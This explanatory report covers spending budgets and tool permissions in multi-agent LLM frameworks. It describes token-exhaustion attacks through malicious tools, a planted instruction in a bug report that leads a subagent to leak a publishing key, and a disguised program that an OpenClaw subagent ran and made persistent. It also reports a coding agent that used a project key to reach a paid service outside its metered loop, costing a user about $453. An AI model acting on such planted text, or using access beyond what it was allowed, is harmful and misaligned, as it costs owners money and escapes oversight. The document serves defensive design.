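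The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned, a figure better treated as a minimum than as a rate. IAL-Scan handles only Python and eight frameworks, and it has trouble with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on the meaning of a text. It cannot detect whether an agent is making progress, so a bounded loop that does nothing useful passes the check. It would probably also miss most whole-task delegation in a product such as Claude Code, where the source code contains only an ordinary agent loop with a spawn tool and the repetition comes from what the model writes. The researchers confirmed by reading the code that the loops they counted could run away, but their count does not measure how often such loops have harmed users.

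### A catalogue of reported overruns

Some users have reported paying for runaway agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected their reports from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and public problem reports, called issues. Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and kept those that had a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the issues of the remaining 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop", "recursion" and "runaway".

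Of 167 candidate pages, 110 met at least one of three criteria: a stated loss in dollars or tokens, a specific cause, or a maintainer's acknowledgment of the problem. Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns. The others are 28 gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and five borderline cases.

Khan sorted all 110 entries, not only the 63 overruns, by mechanism. Retry loops are the largest group with 27 entries, followed by poor visibility of costs with 22. Growing context and growing storage have 13 each, missing budget controls 12, and delegation to several agents 11. Provider settings that a framework silently dropped and the cost of images and other media have 6 each.

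Some entries show safeguards adding to the bill. Both entries on Claude Code involve loops in compaction, and one user reported spending $235 in four days. In an entry on the Mastra framework, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to two million tokens in a single call. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, reported by one user of the danswer project. These sums are far too small to threaten a large company.

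The counts of 27 and 11 are rough because two people who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately. Khan had a second person repeat the sorting and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.44 for the eight mechanisms. The raters agreed fairly well on costs that users could not see (0.78) and on media (0.65), so the disagreement lies largely in the other groups, including retries and delegation. Those two are hard to separate because a parent that keeps restarting a failed child is doing both.

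Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, when the raters labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. But these labels do not exactly match the division used to count the 63 confirmed overruns, and Khan says the distinction between an unfixed bug and a feature request is the least reliable.

The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported them and then searched for words that describe them. In a separate check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without that filter and found likely cases in 12. Only one person coded this sample, and much of the evidence was just a title and a first comment, but the check still suggests that the original search terms did not create the pattern. The evidence supports Khan's conclusion that the failure recurs across independently developed projects,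 though the number of deployments affected is unknown.

### Deliberate exhaustion

An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of loop that starts by accident, by giving an agent ordinary-looking input that leads it to repeat work or start more processes at its owner's expense. The attacker only needs a way to make the agent read text they supply, not the owner's password or access to the owner's machine.

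*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents that could send messages and run commands on a server. A person who did not own the agents tried four times to draw them into a loop. In the mildest test, an agent had to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes when it found them stable. When asked to monitor a file that it was also updating, the agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the longest test, two agents had to respond whenever the other posted, and they continued for at least nine days.

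That conversation was cheap. It used about 60,000 tokens, an average of under 7,000 a day, which is less than the first prompt in the arithmetic above. More worryingly, it had no designated end. A turn limit on each agent would probably not have helped if every incoming message started a new run with a fresh count, as is usual for chat agents. It would not have stopped the background scripts either, since they ran outside the agent's loop. In another of the experiments, storage ran out before cost became a problem, when ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each made the email server stop working.

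People can also misjudge whether a loop exists. The researchers designed these tests after an owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut one down in a panic. It later turned out that every few messages, a user had been prompting them to continue.

An attacker who controls a tool can drive token use much higher. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with tools whose responses drew the agent into many long, unnecessary calls before giving it the real result. The smallest increase in average output per query was about 65-fold, and the largest was 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The agents still usually completed their tasks, so an owner who checks only the answers would see little wrong. With one Llama model, the attack succeeded and the final answer was correct for 96.2% of queries, compared with a 98.1% success rate without the attack.

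Zhou and colleagues capped each model reply at 16,384 tokens, which limited each call but not the whole run. A turn limit on B has the same gap if R can restart B. The factor is enormous partly because the normal replies were so short, and the tests ran in a simulator, not in a commercial product.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured input instead of output, because a tool's response adds to the cost of every later call. Across 243 runs, a session's total input reached up to 14,293 times the size of its first prompt. This ratio is easy to misread, because even without an attacker, the forty-call session in the first section's arithmetic has a ratio of 196.

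Among the sessions with a known price, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session, which cost 2.5 cents. The median attack cost 72 cents. An attacker would have to repeat such sessions many times to cause a serious loss, though an automated system might process thousands of requests before anyone checked the bill. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were already old when the paper appeared, so newer models may behave differently.

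Some models ended the loop themselves. In all nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3, the session ended within two turns, but other attacks on the same model lasted longer and cost much more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an owner cannot rely on the model to stop in time. They also cite *Clawdrain*, which found that a malicious skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do, increased token use six- to sevenfold in a realistic installation of OpenClaw. This increase is far smaller than those in the laboratory tests and perhaps closer to what an owner would see.

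As a defence, Zhang and colleagues propose that the framework check four quantities before each model call: the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls, and the money spent so far. At the medium setting, the growth limit stops a session if the prompt has grown since the last call by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first prompt. The other limits are for input that grows too slowly to trigger this rule.

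The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against strict, medium and loose versions of the limits, and all three stopped every attack. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sessions with the medium thresholds in mind. None cost more than about 10.5 cents before a limit ended it. In 1,050 harmless runs, the growth rule raised two false alarms.

Shortening the history also reduces the damage, but how well it works depends on what replaces the old text. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only two of twelve cases when the framework deleted old tool responses, but in ten or eleven, depending on the provider, when it replaced them with short summaries of the facts. This result supports the concern of a smolagents framework maintainer, quoted by Khan, who refused to cut long steps automatically because doing so could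 introduce silent errors.

Tight limits also stop legitimate work. The medium setting allows 15 tool calls per session, which many programming tasks would exceed. In a test with 24 longer tasks, agents with a fixed limit of ten cents completed 13. When the framework released more money each time it could verify progress, they completed 22. The framework can verify B's progress by counting passing tests, but it has no such measure for A's review.

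Zhou and colleagues measured single agents, as did Zhang and colleagues. In an agent tree, every child that uses a malicious tool can incur the inflated cost separately, and a per-session limit allows total spending to grow with the number of sessions. With a limit of ten cents each, 200 subagents could spend $20 in total without any of them exceeding it.

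## Budgets shared by an agent tree

A shared budget sets one limit on the combined usage of the root agent and all its descendants. Tracking that usage is simple when one agent works alone but harder when several run at once, because the framework can measure a model call's usage only after the call ends.

### What a budget can count

A budget can limit several resources, which differ in when the framework can determine how much is used and in how usage adds up across parallel children.

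| Resource | When the framework knows the amount | Combined use of two parallel children |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Calls | Before the call | The sum |
| Tokens | Input roughly beforehand, output afterwards | The sum |
| Money | Afterwards, from token counts and prices | The sum |
| Processor time | While the program runs | The sum |
| Elapsed time | While the program runs | The longer of the two, if they start together |

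Calls are the easiest to limit, but they differ widely in price. A call with *x* input tokens and *y* output tokens costs *px + qy*, where *p* and *q* are the provider's prices per input and output token. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 2,000 tokens in and 200 out costs 0.9 cents, and one with 150,000 in and 8,000 out costs 57 cents. Fifty calls of the first size would cost 45 cents, and fifty of the second would cost $28.50.

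A token limit comes closer to a money limit but still differs from it, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens in this example, and a child may run on a cheaper model than its parent. Khan adds that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

Elapsed time also needs different arithmetic when agents run in parallel. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent a budget for iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. In its worked example, three children have time limits of 120, 30 and 60 seconds, which are added to get 210. Adding the limits is safe, but if the children run in parallel, they finish within 120 seconds and the other 90 go unused.

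### Checking after a call or reserving before it

The simplest spending control adds up costs as calls finish and refuses new calls once the total reaches the budget. Ye and Tan (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Contracts* that such a control cannot stop a single expensive call from pushing the total over the budget.

The overshoot grows with the number of calls in flight. Let *B* be the budget, *c* the most that one call can cost and *n* the most calls that can run at once. When the framework admits the last call, the recorded total is still below *B*. At most *n* calls, including the new one, are then running with their costs unrecorded, and together they can add *nc*. The final total is therefore less than

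*B + nc*.

If an agent tree has a $10 budget and makes 20 calls at once, each costing up to 50 cents, its total spending can reach just under $20. A single agent making one call at a time would stay below $10.50.

A stricter check admits a call only if its maximum cost fits within the remaining budget. The recorded total is then at most *B − c* when the last call starts, so the final total is at most *B + (n − 1)c*. This eliminates the overshoot for one agent working alone. For 20 simultaneous calls, the maximum total falls only from $20 to $19.50, because the check still doesn't count the cost of calls that have started but not finished.

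A reservation counts those calls too. The framework sets aside the most a call could cost, then corrects the amount when the provider reports the actual usage:

```
reserve(r):                    # nothing else may touch the budget meanwhile
    if spent + held + r > budget:
        refuse the call
    held = held + r

settle(r, actual):             # nothing else may touch the budget meanwhile
    held  = held - r
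    spent = spent + actual
```

If no call costs more than its reservation, `spent + held` cannot exceed the budget. The framework calculates *r* by estimating the input and assuming the model will write as much as the request permits. At the prices above, a request with 40,000 input tokens and a limit of 8,000 output tokens needs a reservation of 24 cents. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 13.5 cents and the remaining 10.5 cents return to the budget.

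Khan compared two versions of reservation, two controls that check after each call, and three frameworks with limits on steps, iterations or turns. Khan ran each control ten times on each of three models, using a task that provokes retries and a spending cap of $0.0054. The figures are average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
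| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No completed run |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check in the program after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check at a gateway after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation with a rough estimate | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Reservation with a cautious estimate | 12% | 0% | 34% |

In the runs that reached 1,395%, the agent finished its task before reaching CrewAI's five-iteration limit. With the same limit, GPT-4o mini spent only 80% of the cap, so the cost of five iterations depended on the model. The percentages also reflect Khan's very small cap. The largest average was about 7.5 cents, so none of the averages would have exceeded a ten-cent cap.

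Both controls that check the budget after a call exceeded the cap by roughly the price of the call that crossed it. Reservation with a rough estimate did no better on two of the models because it set aside too little. The cautious version never exceeded the cap, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it refused the first call, so the agent did no work. A cap must be large enough for at least one reservation, or it will block the task.

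### The delegation race

Suppose R has $10 left and starts three children at once: A, B and a new one, D, which writes the release notes. Each child's job costs $8. A reads the balance, sees $10 and begins its job. B and D read the balance before A has recorded any spending, so they also see $10 and begin. When all three have finished, they have spent $24.

Each child followed its rule, and if they had run one after another, they would have stayed within the budget. A would have left $2, and B and D would have stopped. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which step happens first. It's easy to miss in testing because a developer may well start one child at a time.

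One remedy is to check the budget and reserve money in a single step, protected by a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. Once A reserves $8, only $2 remains, so B and D cannot start. Agents hold the lock only while checking and reserving, so those whose reservations fit can still call the model in parallel.

The other remedy is to divide the money before the children start. R gives each of them $3 and keeps $1. No two agents read the same balance any more, so the race disappears. The division has to obey a conservation rule: the parent's remainder plus the children's shares equals the parent's former budget, here

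*1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10*.

The rule holds at every level. If A spawns C and gives it $1, A keeps $2, and all the balances still add up to $10. Spending moves money from a balance to the total spent, and a finished child's leftover money returns to its parent, so the balances plus the total spent always equal $10. Since no balance may fall below zero, the tree cannot spend more than $10, whatever its shape.

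Conservation also limits runaway spawning, because a new agent's funds must come from the existing budget. In a full tree with five children per agent and five levels of subagents, a $10 budget averages about a quarter of a cent for each of the 3,905 subagents, which is too little for many of them to make a single call.

A $10 budget can't cover three $8 jobs under either remedy. With the lock, one child finishes its job and the other two do nothing. With equal shares, no child can afford its job, and if the jobs consist of many small calls, all three may stop partway with nothing usable.

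Khan reproduced the race with three children that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, compared with an estimate of 31. Khan ran every arrangement 30 times. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

| Arrangement | Cap | Children that ran | Spent | Runs over the cap |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
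| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares, larger cap | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With a cap of 60, an equal split gave each of the three children 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start. At the same cap, one child ran with the locked counter. With a cap of 100, each equal share was 33, and all three children finished.

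The 30 repetitions show little more than a single run would, because Khan used the model's least random setting and the timing barely varied. They show how the fault works but not how often it happens in practice. When Khan varied the cap, the unlocked counter overspent only if the cap was below 69, the combined cost of the three calls. A faulty counter can therefore stay within a generous budget for months. Khan also tested a second locked counter, which never overspent either, but its calls cost only about 1 each, so three of them could not have reached 60 even without a lock.

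Khan wrote the versions with equal shares in Rust, whose compiler can stop a program from copying a value or using it after giving it away. Khan's library applies this rule to budgets, so a program that hands the same budget to two children does not compile, and a developer cannot cause this race by forgetting a lock. The locked counter in ordinary Python kept to the cap just as well, but Python does not catch a missing lock. Few developers can use Rust's check, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of overruns is written in Rust.

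### Dividing a budget down the tree

The conservation rule doesn't set the size of each share. Ye and Tan offer three methods, and each first sets aside a reserve of 10 to 15% for coordination and surprises. If the parent can't tell how hard the tasks are, it divides the rest equally. With $10, a 10% reserve and three children, each gets (10 − 1)/3 = $3, as in the example. If the parent can estimate difficulty, it divides the rest in proportion, so weights of 4, 3 and 2 give $4, $3 and $2. In the third method, the children request amounts and a coordinator decides, with caps to guard against excessive claims.

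Unused money returns to a common pool. If A finishes after spending $1.80, the pool grows from $1 to $2.20, and R can pass some of it to B. This helps because the first guess at the shares will often be wrong. The framework must wait until A's last call has settled, or it could give B money that A has already spent.

The parent's reserve has to cover reading the reports and acting on them, and the amount needed depends partly on how the reports arrive. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou et al., 2026) gave nine agents the same tasks with subagent results delivered either one at a time or all together. When results arrived one at a time, eight of the nine used more tokens and all nine completed fewer tasks. A parent that reacts to each report as it arrives may therefore need a larger reserve.

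In Ye and Tan's design, a share is part of an "agent contract", which specifies the input, required output, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and ending conditions. A parent that delegates work writes a smaller contract for each child, and the children's resource limits may not add up to more than the parent's own. The framework shows each agent how much it has left, but also measures use after every action and halts an agent that has reached a limit, even if the agent ignored this information.

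Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents with a total of 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of conservation, meaning that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total. An agent could still exceed its own share. In one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the framework halted it. This happened because the framework checks usage after a call, and a 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000 tokens.

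Their best-known figure, a 90% reduction in token use, comes from another experiment, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Across 70 problems, average use fell from 34,606 tokens without a contract to 3,461 with one. The token limit was 50,000, far above the average in either group, so it probably explains little of the difference in a typical run. The contract also cut the maximum number of iterations from six to three and showed the agents how much of their budget was left. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

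Talluri and colleagues check how a budget is divided before the first model call, so a developer learns of an impossible plan before paying for it. The framework plans the tree, adds each parent's own expected usage to its children's budgets, and rejects the plan if the total for any resource exceeds the parent's budget. A parent can easily give away too much. In their example, the orchestrator has 30 iterations and 100 calls and gives all of them to its three children. Under the framework's rule, it could then make no calls of its own, not even to read the results.

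The proof that the tree stays within its budget assumes that every tool use has a cost fixed in advance. When costs vary, as they do with a model's output, it guarantees only that the expected total stays within budget. The plan also has to be complete, so if agent A decides halfway through its review to spawn agent C, the framework has to run the check again.

### Charging every ancestor

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses an approach based on operating systems, recording each use of a resource against the agent responsible and all its ancestors. If agent C, whose ancestors are A and R, uses 2,000 tokens, the counts for C, A and R each rise by 2,000. The count for B, which is not an ancestor of C, stays the same. The tree has still used only 2,000 tokens, although they appear in three counts.

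A new call by C has to fit within the limits of C, its parent A and the root R. R's limit bounds the whole tree, and the limit of the agent at the top of each branch bounds that branch. This would work even if the children's limits added up to more than their parent's. If R had a limit of 100,000 tokens, A and B could each have a limit of 60,000. A could then use more than half of R's budget when B needs little, and R's limit would still cap the tree's total at 100,000.

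That flexibility leaves B with no guaranteed amount. In a test by Khan, four subagents drew on a common pool of five cents. They stayed within it, but one made eleven calls and another only two, because the pool was first come, first served. Fixed shares would have reserved money for the slower agent. A framework can combine the two methods, but if it subtracts C's share from A's budget and also charges A for what C spends, it counts the same money twice.

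Agent libOS separates a quick check, which rejects work that clearly cannot fit but holds nothing back, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum. Before a model call it reserves one call and the most input and output tokens that the call may use. The settlement then depends on what happened:

- If the call finished, the framework charges the measured use and releases the rest.
- If it is certain that the call never started, the framework releases the whole reservation.
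- If the call may have started but the outcome is unknown, for instance after a crash, the framework charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement.

Under the last rule, the framework can charge for work that never took place. Without the rule, a program that repeatedly crashed and restarted could spend money each time without raising its recorded total, which is worse for a cap. The reservations survive a restart, so the framework can settle them afterwards.

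Zhang cautions that these counters do not measure money or the provider's bill. One recorded call may include several attempts to reach the provider. The system treats a budget purely as a limit, so an agent with tokens left still needs permission for each action. Zhang's main results concern completed tasks and unauthorised actions, and do not show how much the accounting would save.

### Errors in the estimate

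Reservation requires a cost estimate that is never too low, and estimates that safe are usually far too high. The default method in Khan's library measures the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. Khan puts the resulting estimate at four to six times the actual cost. The median is only 2.5 times the actual cost, but some estimates are so high that the average is 6.2 times.

Large reservations block other work, even though they do not raise the bill. Suppose calls cost 20 cents each and the framework reserves $1 for each. A budget of $10 then supports only ten calls at once, although it could pay for 50. The framework also refuses every new call once less than $1 remains. In Khan's trial with Rig, a Rust framework, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. It completed 22 tasks and stopped at 4.04 cents, with almost a fifth of the budget unspent.

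A method that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median estimate to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought it close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Over forty calls, the delay is roughly 38 to 70 seconds, which is acceptable for an overnight run but annoying for a developer who is waiting.

The estimate leaves out some costs. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, and providers bill for it. According to Khan, this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the ordinary output limit does not cover it. A 1,000-token reply could therefore incur charges for up to 50,000 more tokens. Khan advises developers to set the provider's own limit on reasoning and add that amount to the reservation. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to the reservation for each call.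 For these models, Khan treats the provider's controls as the first line of defence and reservation as the second.

The settlement can be wrong too, because the framework relies on the provider's report of what a call used. Khan cites problem reports from Pydantic AI, an agent framework, in which that figure was missing or incorrect. If someone cancels a reply partway through, the final count may never arrive. The framework then returns too much to the budget and allows calls that the budget can't cover.

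Khan simulated this fault with 1,000 sessions for each degree of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot across all 1,000 was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. In a matching run, comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23%. The simulation did not measure how often providers misreport, but it shows that a framework cannot detect the error from its own records.

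### Where the meter sits

A budget covers only the spending its meter can detect. A meter inside the agent loop records the calls the loop makes. If the agent writes and launches a script that calls a provider directly, the loop records only that it ran a command.

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, Codex user dev112 (2026) reports losing about $453 to charges that a coding agent ran up outside the user's subscription plan. In July 2026, ten coding-agent sessions were working through a large set of images and videos on the plan. One session wrote scripts that called the provider's pay-per-use service with a key from a configuration file in the project folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day and used 62.2 million tokens. The agent's own request log contained none of these requests, and the user found the charges on the billing page.

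The account comes from the user, who quotes transcripts and billing exports, but no independent source has confirmed it. The order of events is also uncertain. The post says that the agent turned to the paid service after it reached its subscription limit, yet in the quoted transcript the limit message comes near the end, after the scripts. In either order, the subscription limit had no effect on pay-per-use calls, because the provider billed the two separately.

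The user had also set a monthly spending limit of $600 for the organisation, but the July bill was $812.47. The user does not know why, and concludes that such a limit should be treated as a warning rather than a way to stop spending. Khan rates provider limits as the strongest kind because a program on the customer's machine cannot get around them. Both can be right, because a provider can refuse every further call, but a setting labelled as a limit may not make it do so. A developer can check beforehand by setting a $1 limit on a test account and trying to exceed it.

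Three places can hold the meter, and each covers something that the others miss.

| Place of the cap | What it can cover | What it misses |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Framework | Each agent and branch of the tree, with reservations before a call | Calls by scripts and other programs outside the loop |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, from any program and to several providers | Calls that go directly to a provider with another key |
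| Provider | Every call billed to an account, workspace or key | Spending at other providers, and usually which agent made the call |

Only the framework has a record that C belongs to A, so only it can divide $10 between them. All eight frameworks that Ye and Tan compared had iteration limits and timeouts, but none had a budget in money or a conservation rule for delegated work. Anthropic's kit for building agents, which was not among the eight, has the dollar cap described earlier, which includes the children's spending. Anthropic's description of what happens when a run reaches the cap suggests that the kit checks recorded costs. If so, calls already in flight could push the total past the cap.

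A gateway is a server that forwards model calls and keeps an account for each key. LiteLLM, the gateway in Khan's test, checked the cost after each call, so it let through the call that crossed the cap. Other gateways keep a balance and refuse requests when it runs out, though they can't halt a call that is already running. A gateway can also serve agents on several machines, whereas the budgets in Khan's Rust library exist only within a single running program.

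After the loss, dev112 recommended setting a separate budget for each key at the provider and keeping other keys where the agent cannot read them. In the example tree, the developer would create one key for the whole run, give it a $10 limit and remove every other key from the agents' reach. A script written by C could then spend only from the same $10. The framework could still reserve part of that $10 for each call and divide the rest among A, B and C.

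If the outer meter checks spending only after each call, the developer can allow for overshoot by setting the threshold below the budget *B*. With at most *n* calls running at once, each costing at most *c*, spending can exceed the threshold by just under *nc*, so a threshold of *B − nc* keeps the total below *B*. For example, with at most 20 calls at once and at most five cents per call, a threshold of $9 keeps spending below $10. The gateway has to enforce the limit of 20 itself, because a framework's cap on running subagents does not count calls made by scripts.

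## Tools and permissions that a subagent receives

What a subagent can do depends on its tools, the permission rules for those tools, and the credentials it can reach, such as passwords and access keys. A budget limits how much of a resource the subagent can use, but it doesn't limit which actions the subagent can take. For example, deleting a database may take a single call that costs less than a cent.

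### Four ways to choose a child's tools

In the table below, *P* is the parent's set of tools. The examples come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, which describes Claude Code as of July 2026.

| Method | The child's tools | Example in Claude Code |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Inherit everything | *P* | A subagent defined without a tool list, apart from a few tools tied to the main conversation |
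| Inherit with a deny list | *P* minus the tools on the list | A subagent that gets every tool except the two that write and edit files |
| Allow list | The tools in *P* that are also on the list | A code reviewer that can only read and search files |
| Fixed by role | The role's own set | The built-in Explore agent, which is read-only |

Deny lists and allow lists differ most when somebody adds a tool. If the developer connects R to the company's email after writing the lists, a child with a deny list can send email, but a child with an allow list cannot.

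An allow list or a deny list can fail to restrict a subagent if it leaves the subagent a very broad tool, such as the shell. Anthropic's example of a deny list removes the writing and editing tools but keeps the shell. Its example of a restricted researcher has an allow list that includes the shell, yet Anthropic states that this subagent can't edit or write files. A shell command can edit and write files if the permission rules let it run.

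Two principles help a developer choose. Under least privilege, an agent gets only what its task requires. Under attenuation, a parent may pass on only permissions it holds, and may narrow them. In the example tree, attenuation means that

*P(C) ⊆ P(A) ⊆ P(R)*,

so no descendant can do more than R. Full inheritance satisfies attenuation but usually violates least privilege. A role's fixed set can do the opposite, if the role needs a tool that the parent lacks.

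The principles can also conflict. Suppose A only reads code, but C needs a shell to reproduce the suspected fault. Under attenuation, A can give C a shell only if A has one too, even though A's own work does not require it. The same applies at every level, so the root agent must hold every tool and permission that any descendant will need.

### A summariser that inherits a shell

Suppose agent R can read and edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages, and a settings file on the machine contains the key for publishing releases. R spawns subagent D to write the release notes by summarising a folder of bug reports. D only needs to read that folder, but by default it inherits all of R's tools.

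One of the bug reports, submitted by a stranger, contains a planted instruction to send the publishing key to an outside address. If D's model follows it, the result depends on which tools and permissions D received.

| D receives | What the planted text could achieve |
| :-- | :-- |
| All of R's tools | D reads the key and sends it out |
| File reading anywhere on the machine | D cannot send the key, but can copy it into its report to R |
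| File reading in the one folder | D can distort the summary or include instructions aimed at R |

Restricting D prevents the direct theft but, as with any restricted subagent, its report still goes to a parent with more access.

A subagent with few tools may still be able to use credentials. In OpenClaw, a subagent uses the credentials stored for its own agent, with the shared ones as a fallback. No setting isolates an agent from the shared credentials, so a developer who wants to keep a credential from a subagent has to store it elsewhere. A program that obtains a key can also use it outside the framework, as the scripts did in the $453 loss described earlier.

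### The role rule and its test on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues turn least privilege into a condition that a framework can check. If *ρ(b)* is the role of subagent *b* and *τ(ρ(b))* is the set of resources authorised for that role, then

*Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))*.

The authorised set for a summariser might contain only the bug reports. D's inherited shell is outside that set, so the condition is not met. But the condition is only as strict as the sets. If somebody authorises a shell for every role, full inheritance meets the condition.

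The researchers tested OpenClaw version 3.13 in a container with invented data. They kept most default settings but switched on command-line access. At that time, a subagent received every tool except four for managing sessions. They started a subagent with a prompt unrelated to running commands, then told it to run a disguised harmful program. The subagent ran the program and set it to start again at the next login. OpenClaw neither blocked any step nor asked for approval. The disguise was meant to get around the model vendor's safeguards, so a model's refusal offers some protection, but a simple trick defeated it in this case.

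The researchers also tested whether a subagent inherits context from the main agent. They taught the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword, then had it spawn a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the keyword to the subagent, it read the file too. A malicious instruction could pass from the main agent to a subagent in the same way, and the subagent's surplus tools would let it act on the instruction.

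Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five more vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. All five models reproduced the failures, and the researchers conclude that the fault lies in the framework. That seems right for tool access, because the framework lacks the check whichever model runs. But the researchers give no success rates, so the results don't show how often the attacks work. A newer model might refuse more of the instructions.

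Cai and colleagues also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Neither limits a subagent's resources by role, but both were harder to exploit. Their subagents exist only for a single task and start from a prompt written for their role, not from a copy of the parent's conversation. They also have fewer ways to interact with the outside. Hermes searches commands for keywords and asks the user to confirm critical ones, which leaves the decision to people who may know little about security. The researchers attribute most of the protection in both frameworks to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

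### What still holds in current OpenClaw

OpenClaw has changed its rules since those tests. According to its *Sub-agent tool policy* of 26 October 2026, a subagent starts with the tool policy of its parent or, if it runs as a different agent, of that agent. OpenClaw then removes a fixed group of tools, such as those for scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions. The developer can restrict the remaining tools with a deny list or an allow list.

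The shell is not in the fixed group. A child still gets a shell if its parent has one, unless somebody removes it, so the finding about resources seems to hold for any installation where nobody has restricted the child's tools. The finding about credentials also holds there.

The finding about context is now only partly true. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary subagent starts with a clean conversation, while one attached to a chat thread starts by default with a copy of its parent's conversation. Cai and colleagues used persistent subagents on a Discord chat server, so their result may still apply to subagents of that kind. These conclusions rest on documentation because the researchers tested only the earlier version.

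In OpenClaw, a subagent's tools also depend on who made the request. If a chat's rules restrict a sender, that sender's requests can start only background subagents of the same agent, with the same restricted tools and workspace. Otherwise, a guest who was not allowed to run commands could ask for a subagent that could run them.

One new OpenClaw setting deliberately relaxes attenuation. For example, an intake agent may have no shell because it reads messages from strangers, but still need to pass programming work to a coding agent that has one. If the operator names the coding agent as a permitted target, the intake agent's own denials no longer apply to the coding agent. Restrictions from other sources still apply, and the coding agent cannot pass the exception to a third agent. If the operator withdraws the permission, OpenClaw rejects actions that depend on it before they take effect,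 but does not undo those already under way.

This resolves the conflict between attenuation and least privilege, because the intake agent no longer needs a shell to delegate work that requires one. But the intake agent still writes the coding agent's task, so text planted by a stranger may reach the shell indirectly. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

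The rules can change within weeks. The 9 September version of OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* does not include the exception for named targets. In October, the fixed removals also covered child sessions that a user can see and type in. By 24 November, OpenClaw had exempted those sessions because they are interactive. A developer who relied on the built-in removals would have had to notice the change and add a deny list.

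### A registry of capabilities

Cai and colleagues propose that frameworks keep a central record of what each agent may do, which they call an Agent Capability Registry. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
spawn(parent, child, role):
    wanted = tools_for(role)
    if wanted contains anything not in allowed[parent]:
        refuse to create the child
    allowed[child] = wanted          # never changes afterwards

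call(agent, tool):
    if tool is in allowed[agent]:
        run the tool
    else:
        refuse
```

When R spawns D as a summariser, the registry looks up that role and records that D may read the bug reports. The spawn goes ahead because R can read them too. If D's model later requests a shell command, an enforcement point intercepts the request and checks D's entry in the registry. The entry doesn't include shell access, so the framework refuses the command, however persuasive the text that led to it. The full proposal also records structural powers, such as spawning, and checks them the same way.

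Every child's set lies within its parent's and no set changes, so every descendant's set lies within the root's. Cai and colleagues also prove that no agent can use a tool outside its entry, which follows from the check provided that every action passes through it. Roles with a shell weaken the guarantee considerably, because a shell can run any command, including one that starts an unregistered agent.

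The ban on later changes protects against escalation because an attacker cannot trick an agent into calling a function for changing entries if none exists. But the ban also prevents the developer from revoking a permission. If B starts to misuse its web access halfway through the tests, the developer can only stop B and start a replacement with fewer tools, losing the context B has built up.

A one-way rule would avoid this. The registry could allow removals but no additions, so that

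*allowed(b) at a later time ⊆ allowed(b) at an earlier time*.

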